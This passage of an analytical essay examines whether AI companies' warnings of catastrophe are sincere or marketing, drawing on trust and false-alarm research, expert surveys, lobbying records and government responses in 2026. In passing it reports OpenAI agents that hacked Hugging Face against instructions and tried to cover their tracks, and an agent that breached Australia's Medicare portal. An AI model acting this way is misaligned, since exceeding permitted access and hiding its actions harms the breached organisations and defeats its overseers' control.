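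Gioino's comparison with airlines has limits, because airlines could improve safety quietly under regulators' supervision, without persuading passengers that flying was dangerous. Amodei wants new laws and a slower industry, which he can hardly ask for without describing the danger. Gioino argues more convincingly that engineers, business customers and investors tend to see a warning from Anthropic as a sign of diligence, while the wider public may hear only that AI is dangerous.

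Paul Slovic's study *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) suggests that AI companies will find it hard to win back public trust. Slovic asked 103 students to imagine a large nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each of 45 possible news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust a great deal, and good news raised it only a little. Slovic thought this was partly because an accident is a definite event, while a year without one attracts little notice. The one piece of good news that raised trust substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and could legally close it.

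George Cvetkovich and colleagues later found that people's existing trust also affects how they interpret such events. Those who already trust a plant's managers give more weight to good news and less to bad. With 45 per cent of Americans reporting no trust at all in AI leaders, another voluntary safety pledge is unlikely to increase trust in the industry much. An outside body that could stop a release would be closer to Slovic's citizen board. The evaluators now at Anthropic can examine the company's practices and report on them, but neither they nor anyone else outside the company can stop a release, which is the kind of power Slovic's students valued.

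### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Critics of extinction warnings often compare them to the boy who cried wolf, and expect people to stop listening when nothing happens. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. The study is the strongest evidence for the cry-wolf effect because it measures real casualties. However, places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the study could not fully adjust for, such as how forecasters work or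 how easily people can find shelter.

Surveys about tornado warnings have mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But these people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the official record, so it is unclear how the false alarms influenced them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter, in a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

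In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. Participants decided night after night whether to treat roads against ice, using a forecast and a recommendation. They trusted and followed the advice less when it was often wrong, but a modest reduction in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped them more. The effect therefore seems to be real but fairly small, and forecasters can limit it by saying how likely the event is.

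The same applies in principle to warnings about AI, because an honest warning of an unlikely event should usually look wrong afterwards. If a speaker issues ten independent warnings, each with a true 10 per cent chance of coming to pass, there is a 35 per cent chance that none will. Suppose a listener began by thinking it equally likely that the speaker's figure was right or that the true chance was only 1 per cent. After ten misses, the listener should still give the speaker a 28 per cent chance of being right. If the speaker had given no figure, the listener could not do this calculation and might conclude that the speaker had been wrong ten times.

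Warnings about AI differ from tornado warnings in two ways. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, and residents can then see whether a tornado came. Most extinction warnings have no expiry date, so people cannot tell a false alarm from an early warning. OpenAI's 2019 fears about the misuse of GPT-2 looked like a false alarm for years, until much better systems made that misuse common. The Weather Service also has nothing to sell, so its false alarms look like mistakes, while a company's may look like proof of a commercial motive.

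Precautions can also make an accurate warning look false. If maintainers fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found before attackers can use them, there will be no wave of attacks, and some people will conclude that Anthropic exaggerated in April. Tornado forecasters rarely have this problem, because taking shelter doesn't stop the tornado.

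## Are the warnings in fact marketing?

AI companies may profit from the warnings even if their staff give them for other reasons or the danger is real. Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" has become shorthand for the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, although he coined it for a different group of people.

### Vinsel's essay and its targets

Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" online in 2021. He thought many critics of technology, mainly academics, journalists and film-makers, believed start-ups' claims about how completely their products would change the world and only replaced the promised benefits with horrors.

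Vinsel's examples included *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former technology workers describe apps that steer what people think and do, and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Facebook earns its money by persuading advertisers that it can influence people in this way. Vinsel thought the evidence for this power was thin, and that critics who took it for granted were helping Facebook sell advertisements. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors.

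Vinsel thought academics had their own reasons to go along with the hype, since grand dangers attract grants and attention. He borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the ones people face now. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he complained that researchers who denounce technology's harms in public often go on to study the latest "emerging" invention, which few people use and which has not yet hurt anyone.

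Other writers then applied "criti-hype" to the AI industry itself. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* still uses the term much as Vinsel did, for newspapers that repeated the dramatic claims of an open letter about AI. A VICE podcast in which Vinsel discussed his essay was titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which shifted suspicion to the companies. By September 2026, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, in Jacobin, was applying the term to warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger.

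The change makes the charge harder to prove. Vinsel accused critics of being gullible, which anyone can test by checking the claims they borrowed. Coxon and Hubinger know more about Anthropic's systems than their accusers do, so the complaint is now about the purpose of the warnings. It combines three claims: that calling a system dangerous advertises its power, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and that fear leads to rules that favour the leading companies.

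### Danger as an advertisement

The paper *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) calls alarmism "sophisticated marketing hype" because a company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also claiming that the technology is immensely powerful and therefore valuable. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the point more lightly, arguing that a system that can wipe out civilisation can surely answer some of your emails.

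The linguist Emily Bender goes further and denies that the technology has the power the warnings describe. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe language models as elaborate autocomplete and treat talk of risks to humanity's survival as part of a scam. In their view, people who promise abundance and people who predict extinction both overestimate the technology.

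The argument that the warnings are marketing looks weak when applied to claims about capability, given the outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview and the proofs from OpenAI that others can check. But no test has substantiated the claim that AI could kill everyone.

Seymour's argument doesn't depend on how well the systems perform. He says a language model is a fixed function with no goals of its own, and "goal" is only a researcher's label for regularities in its output. Warnings of a takeover, he argues, treat that label as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a fair complaint about loose wording, but it matters less for the size of the risk, because a regularity can do damage whether or not anything inside the machine wants the result. According to Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the OpenAI agents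 that hacked Hugging Face had instructions not to use the web and tried to cover their tracks. A security team would have had to respond in the same way even if the agents had no goals of their own.

### A plot, or a convenient belief?

Critics disagree about whether the companies are doing this deliberately. Phillips quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that the industry had spread for years "as a PR game". In his essay a few days later, Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

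Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), argues that the warnings are not a deliberate marketing strategy. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject. There is a 62-page record of their conversation. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between companies and hoped to get them to cooperate. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

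Investors choose among founders, and a founder who sincerely believes that AI will either transform or end the world has a better pitch than one who expects a useful office tool. The companies that grow would then tend to have leaders who believe in the danger, even if nobody lied. Alexander's evidence doesn't count against this explanation. It is very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear in 2013 to raise the price of shares he would sell in 2026, but most careful critics don't claim that he did.

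Seymour adds a motive that dates from the companies' founding. Fear of what others might build was part of the case for starting OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The argument was that if AI is going to be dangerous, conscientious people should build it first. The warning therefore justified the company as well as its product, and would have done so even if the founders sincerely believed it.

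Amodei's early belief also does not explain his timing. He published his call for a slowdown about six weeks before Anthropic released its prospectus. The reason may have been the stock market sale or the July attack on Hugging Face, which he cited, and we cannot tell which from a single date. A longer record might help, because if the need for money set the timing, alarming statements should cluster before fundraising, whatever had just happened in the laboratories. In October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investment, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how much good AI could do. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and said in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Both cases suggest that investors then preferred good news.

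### Companies that play the danger down

If warning of danger helped sell technology, other technology companies should have done it too, but most have played down the danger. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Few people have gained more from the AI boom than Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, and he told the New Yorker that year that he had never worried about the technology.

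The comparison is useful but imperfect, because these companies sell different things. Amazon and Microsoft can make money from shops, software and cloud services whether or not AGI ever arrives, and any panic would hurt them. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to fund systems that did not exist yet, at prices that only a world-changing technology could justify. Warnings about AI could therefore have been very valuable to a start-up even if they were useless to Microsoft.

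Whether a warning works as marketing also depends on the danger it describes. A bank could use a model that can break into almost any network to find the holes in its own, so a warning about that ability also advertises the model. Extinction warnings mostly concern misalignment, and a customer who wants an assistant to handle invoices has no reason to pay more for one that might ignore instructions. The advertising theory therefore fits Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview better than it fits Hubinger's warning about superintelligence, although Hubinger's warning could still excite investors who care mainly about raw ability.

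Some of the people giving warnings have risked or given up money to do so. Alexander's examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Their warnings cannot be advertisements for employers they had left and were accusing of recklessness. But former staff can be sincere even when a company's communications department is calculating, so these cases are better evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe than of why executives issue warnings.

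Alexander also thinks using fear to sell AI would be "incredibly dumb." Serazio himself calls AI a deeply unpopular technology that companies must make acceptable in people's private lives, and warning of extinction is an odd way to do that. Such warnings make more sense as a message to investors, who are a much smaller audience than the public and hear the same warnings.

### What researchers outside the companies believe

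Alexander's other main argument is that experts who don't have a company are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey is part of a series by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that ran earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *FAQ*.

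The 2023 round gives slightly lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 1,321 people who answered one version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

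These answers show that concern is common outside the companies, but not that it is as strong there as inside them. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is at least twice the median answer. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent differs even more from the survey's, because it covered only extinction within the next decade, while the survey question set no deadline and also counted futures in which people survive but lose control. Someone could take the survey as good evidence that the danger deserves attention and still think Hubinger's number was too high.

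Many of the worried researchers were also hopeful. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought that machines able to do every task better than people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of those, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Headlines about extinction leave out this optimism, but the fear is too common among researchers to be called a fringe belief.

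Scientific American criticised the 2023 survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 15 per cent of the invited researchers took part, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for this by comparing groups such as academics and industry staff. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not reply. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are experts in building AI and may have no special skill in forecasting.

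Researchers may have absorbed the companies' story about extinction, but the fear probably did not originate with the companies. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in its summary of Ball, describes extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Yet in the 2016 survey, more than six years before ChatGPT, the median researcher already put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Seymour himself traces the theory to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The companies have since done a great deal to spread the idea.

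Opinion seems to have hardened in 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. After Coxon's resignation, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried, but Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who ignores Amodei because of his financial interest has the same reason to ignore LeCun.

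### Extinction as a distraction

Bender was making the distraction argument by April 2023, when Marketplace interviewed her for *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. She thought people should be more concerned about the harm AI was already causing. By 2026 she was accusing the companies of using an imaginary catastrophe to distract from environmental damage and exploited workers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor also objects to the usual story, but the existential danger she fears is that people will come to see themselves as machines and stop exercising their own judgement.

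The most detailed case that the warnings are marketing comes from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to defend themselves by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, do the reverse and flood the public with warnings of future dangers. He cites a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 that discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. Then, in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of an extinction statement signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and praised the voluntary rules the companies had agreed with the US government. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes,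 she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject.

Kayser-Bril establishes the order of events but doesn't show that one caused the next. Von der Leyen could have wanted a lighter law because European companies complained about its cost. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 still regulated AI used in hiring, lending and policing, and added duties for developers of the most powerful general models. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement between chief executives is unlikely, and suggests that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

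Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little support to the distraction claim among the public. Politicians can also hold both concerns. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of large corporations, planned a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the United States had a strict safety regime.

Luccioni and LaCroix make a version of the marketing argument that polls can't refute, because it concerns blame. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents in the Hugging Face attack made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the technology, when officials could have examined it under ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law. A company could benefit a good deal if courts accepted that account. But such talk also carries a legal risk, because a company that has warned for years about agents escaping control will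 struggle to convince a judge that an escape was unforeseeable.

### Fear and the rules that follow

Luccioni and LaCroix think warnings of catastrophe can support licences, limits based on computing power, and expensive compliance procedures, which large laboratories can afford and small developers cannot. They add that this depends on how governments design the measures. Alexander says the most popular story about what the companies want is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its favour.

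Whether regulation protects large AI companies from competition depends on its design. An annual audit costing $5 million would take 0.5 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $1 billion a year, and 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. Requiring the audit of every developer would protect the larger company, while exempting developers with revenue below $500 million would give the smaller one an advantage. A critic who wants to show regulatory capture therefore has to look at where a company wants the exemption threshold set.

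California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was an early test of whether large AI companies want regulation. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, sparing almost every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The opposition counts against the idea that large AI companies want any regulation they can get. It doesn't refute the capture theory, that companies use fear to get rules against small rivals, because this bill would have done little to hurt them.

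Mistral, a French developer outside the leading group, publishes its models so that customters can adapt them. It told Axios that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone was itself a risk, and that openly available models were the check on it. Mistral had just received a failing grade for safety and has a commercial reason to say this, but its point about concentrated power holds even if the large companies' warnings are honest. Safety rules can also protect the public while helping established companies, as the licensing of medicines does.

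### What would reveal a motive

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's warnings are sincere, but some kinds of evidence would be more likely if the warnings were mainly commercial.

| Evidence | Suggests a commercial motive | Suggests a sincere belief |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff plan a warning around sales or fundraising, or privately give much lower odds | Private estimates match the public ones or exceed them |
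| Lobbying | The company asks for rules in public and fights them in private | It supports rules that bind its own products |
| Timing | Warnings come before fundraising, whatever is happening in the laboratory | Warnings follow incidents or test results, even at awkward moments for the business |
| Safety pledges | The company weakens them when keeping them would start to hurt | It keeps them when that costs sales or a lead |

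Little internal evidence has become public, and what has is mixed. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation that Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei had hired, gave to OpenAI's executives in 2017. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. By his account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley was on one side of that argument and was recalling it nine years later. If he remembered correctly, OpenAI included both people who feared the race and people who wanted to win it, so the company may not have had a single motive.

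In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Internal messages could show whether this is true of them. If it is, their public warnings understate what they believe, whereas marketing usually exaggerates.

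The clearest contradiction in lobbying concerns OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month, Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not by itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. A company could hold both positions honestly, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman had in mind. But OpenAI was selling products that the European rules were about to cover, whereas the licensing he proposed was still hypothetical.

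The most recent evidence comes from safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes an index published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified levels of danger.

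A company that made the pledge for show would probably drop it once the pledge began to constrain it. But a sincere company might also drop it if it thought that pausing alone would only give a less careful rival the lead. An observer might start out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or posing, and expect competition to lead 60 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of posing ones to weaken such a pledge. If the company then weakens its pledge, the observer should lower the estimated chance that it is sincere from 50 per cent to 40. An observer who thinks that a sincere company would almost never weaken its pledge should lower the estimate much further.

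The index has its own bias, because the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its worries. They may therefore judge a revised pledge harshly. Readers can instead compare the old and new wording themselves, because the companies published their pledges. The dates of the changes would help most, since a company that loosened a limit just as its next model was about to cross it has more to explain than one that rewrote its policy a year earlier. Anthropic's later training delay is some evidence that a company that drops a formal promise to pause may still pause.

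## How do vague claims affect lawmakers and regulators?

Lawmakers and regulators need to know what the newest AI systems can do, but often only the developer can measure this, and the developer has a stake in the rules that lawmakers and regulators write. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

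Officials can test a model themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. They also move slowly compared with AI. Amodei made this point in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the leading developers. At that pace, the evidence behind a bill can be out of date before lawmakers vote on it.

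### Reading GPT-5 as a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after teasers that led people to expect much more. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five large American companies were competing and none dominated.

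Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces Sacks's argument that pessimists had wrongly predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores and kept overtaking each other. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reports that he also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

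Sacks was right that no company had pulled away. But similar scores only show that the companies are close together, and five companies can stay level while all improve quickly. METR's measurements, which were public at the time, put GPT-5 near a steep existing trend. Krishnan's conclusion was weaker, since one release that disappoints users can't prove that AGI is far off. Sacks was more careful than some of his critics allowed, since he acknowledged "strong improvement" and wrote that the situation could change.

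The publication Transformer expected the launch of GPT-5 to make preparing for powerful AI seem less urgent to policymakers, and blamed OpenAI for giving that name to a modest improvement. If that is right, exaggerated teasers made some officials too relaxed, because they compared GPT-5 with what OpenAI had promised rather than with earlier models.

It is much harder to show that the launch changed policy. Fortune (2026) reported in January that President Trump was still taking a deregulatory approach, and that Sacks equated calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. But officials already favored this approach before GPT-5 launched, and the launch gave them a new argument for it. Some politicians had tried earlier in 2025 to stop US states from regulating AI, and Amodei argued against the attempt in the New York Times that June, two months before the launch.

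### What officials did about Mythos

Eight months after Sacks's post, the same administration was treating one AI model as an urgent problem. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

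Nearly all the public evidence that day came from Anthropic, so Bessent and Powell were probably acting on what the company had said. Anthropic or government testers may have told them more in private.

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey was alarmed a week later. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world". He wanted central banks and regulators to work out the model's implications quickly.

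On 22 April, eight days after Bailey spoke, a group convened by the Bank concluded that the financial sector was "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). But in late May Bailey said that British banks still could not use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the plan seemed to be caught up in a process with the US administration (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). So both the alarm and the reassurance came before British banks had tried the model. The group may have based its conclusion on drills and existing defences, which would be reasonable evidence of general readiness but little evidence of how the banks would cope with Mythos.

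Britain had its own test results from AISI, but they did not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks, which is what a large bank would most want to know. Bailey wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank was working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and wanted more international coordination on testing the most advanced models before their wider release.

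The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to strengthen their cybersecurity but were not looking to regulate AI in the sector, partly because the technology was moving so fast (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*).

By mid-May, officials in Washington were "spooked" by the newest models, but early talk of federal safety reviews had slowed because members of the administration disagreed and were busy with Trump's summit with China (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)). Several European governments were seeking access to run their own tests. By late June, the administration was intervening so often that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining about an "ad hoc crackdown" that they thought worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according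 to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, citing Politico.

Officials can doubt a company's claim and still have good reason to take cheap precautions. Suppose an attack would cost the banks $10 billion, and $100 million of emergency repairs would prevent half the damage. The repairs are worth making if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of $5 billion is $100 million. A law that prevented the same damage but cost the industry $2 billion would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40 per cent. An official who put the chance at 10 per cent would have good reason to warn the bankers but not to pass the law. The meeting on 7 April is therefore good evidence that Bessent and Powell took the claim seriously, but not that they believed all of it.

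### Tired of mixed messages

In August, members of the House of Representatives asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Their letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), called advanced models "a clear risk" and cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their own test models had hacked other organisations. The lawmakers relied on the companies' disclosures, though hacked organisations can confirm what happened to them.

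After Amodei's September essay, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that Congress lacked the agreement seen among chief executives. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in a Senate committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the warnings were running into "political intransigence".

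David Sacks suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). This is hard to believe, because Coxon gave up his equity and accused Anthropic of irresponsibility.

Curi and Fried (2026) report in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* that lawmakers in both parties were frustrated with companies that welcomed regulation in general but could be unhelpful with the details. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said "They've been playing games" and that he had lost trust in OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's withdrawal from a hearing. The companies gave officials some reason for irritation. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went to the White House while Sam Altman presented the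 company's new products at its developer conference in San Francisco. OpenAI was advertising more than 20 launches, days after it scrapped the release of an updated version of its most powerful model over safety concerns.

OpenAI replied that it had taken part constructively in dozens of meetings, and that a recent jump in capabilities had made it revisit its assumptions. One senior Democratic aide called the company accessible and straightforward, even when the two disagreed about a bill, but thought the industry as a whole could be slow and indecisive.

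By late October the complaints were louder. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers heard executives switch between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Republican Senator John Curtis of Utah said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state assembly member and computer scientist, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

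Khanna and Sacks both distrust the AI companies, but Khanna has proposed "kill switch" legislation to contain rogue AI systems, while Sacks opposes much of the regulation the companies ask for. An official who doubts a chief executive's motives may still think the technology is dangerous, as many members of the public do.

### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

The laws that Amodei proposed on 30 November would let the government block training or a release, in addition to requiring audits and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these requirements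 would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Terry (2026) calls the plan's reception outside Anthropic "chilly" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

Sacks had already attacked the scope of a bill that Anthropic drafted in October. The bill would have classified a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the threshold would eventually include most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

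Sacks, a technology investor who also has interests of his own, has a point about fixed thresholds. If training a model of that size costs $20 million today and the price of computation falls by 30 per cent a year, it would cost about $3.4 million in five years, which many start-ups could afford. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or exempting companies with low revenue, so his objection is more a reason to change the bill than to reject it.

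Amodei had expected the accusation, writing in his September essay that Anthropic would keep arguing for regulation even when this led to charges of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In November, he argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that they need to slow down at the "most treacherous stretch". He rejected a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thought voluntary promises were not enough, since only a law can bind every company.

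Two details of the plan count against the capture theory. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would prefer one lenient national standard and a legal shield. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both points, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

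The October bill, however, would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed. A senior Anthropic policy official later walked back parts of the bill, and Curi reports that this increased distrust in Washington. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress sets rigorous federal rules, which is consistent with both documents if it considered its own bill rigorous. Still, an official who had read the October draft could reasonably wonder which version would survive negotiations.

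Karpf's point about the race leads to a stronger objection than Sacks's. If every lab has to wait equally long before using a new model, the leader is likely to stay ahead. But OpenAI asked for limits too. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies jointly restrict how smart superintelligence may become relative to humans, and that they prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

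Under this proposal, an inspector could check whether a company waited 60 days, but a limit on how smart a system can be is too vague to enforce until someone chooses a test and a score. Legislators would have to choose both, with help from the companies that would have to obey the limit.

### Late and selective notice

Officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard of. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

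The delay alone doesn't show that OpenAI hid the breach, because a company may need weeks to discover what an agent did and whom it affected. To judge whether OpenAI hid it, Australian officials would need to know when its staff first noticed. But during those months the government could not distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had not reported yet. Outsiders face the same problem in Dye's model of silence.

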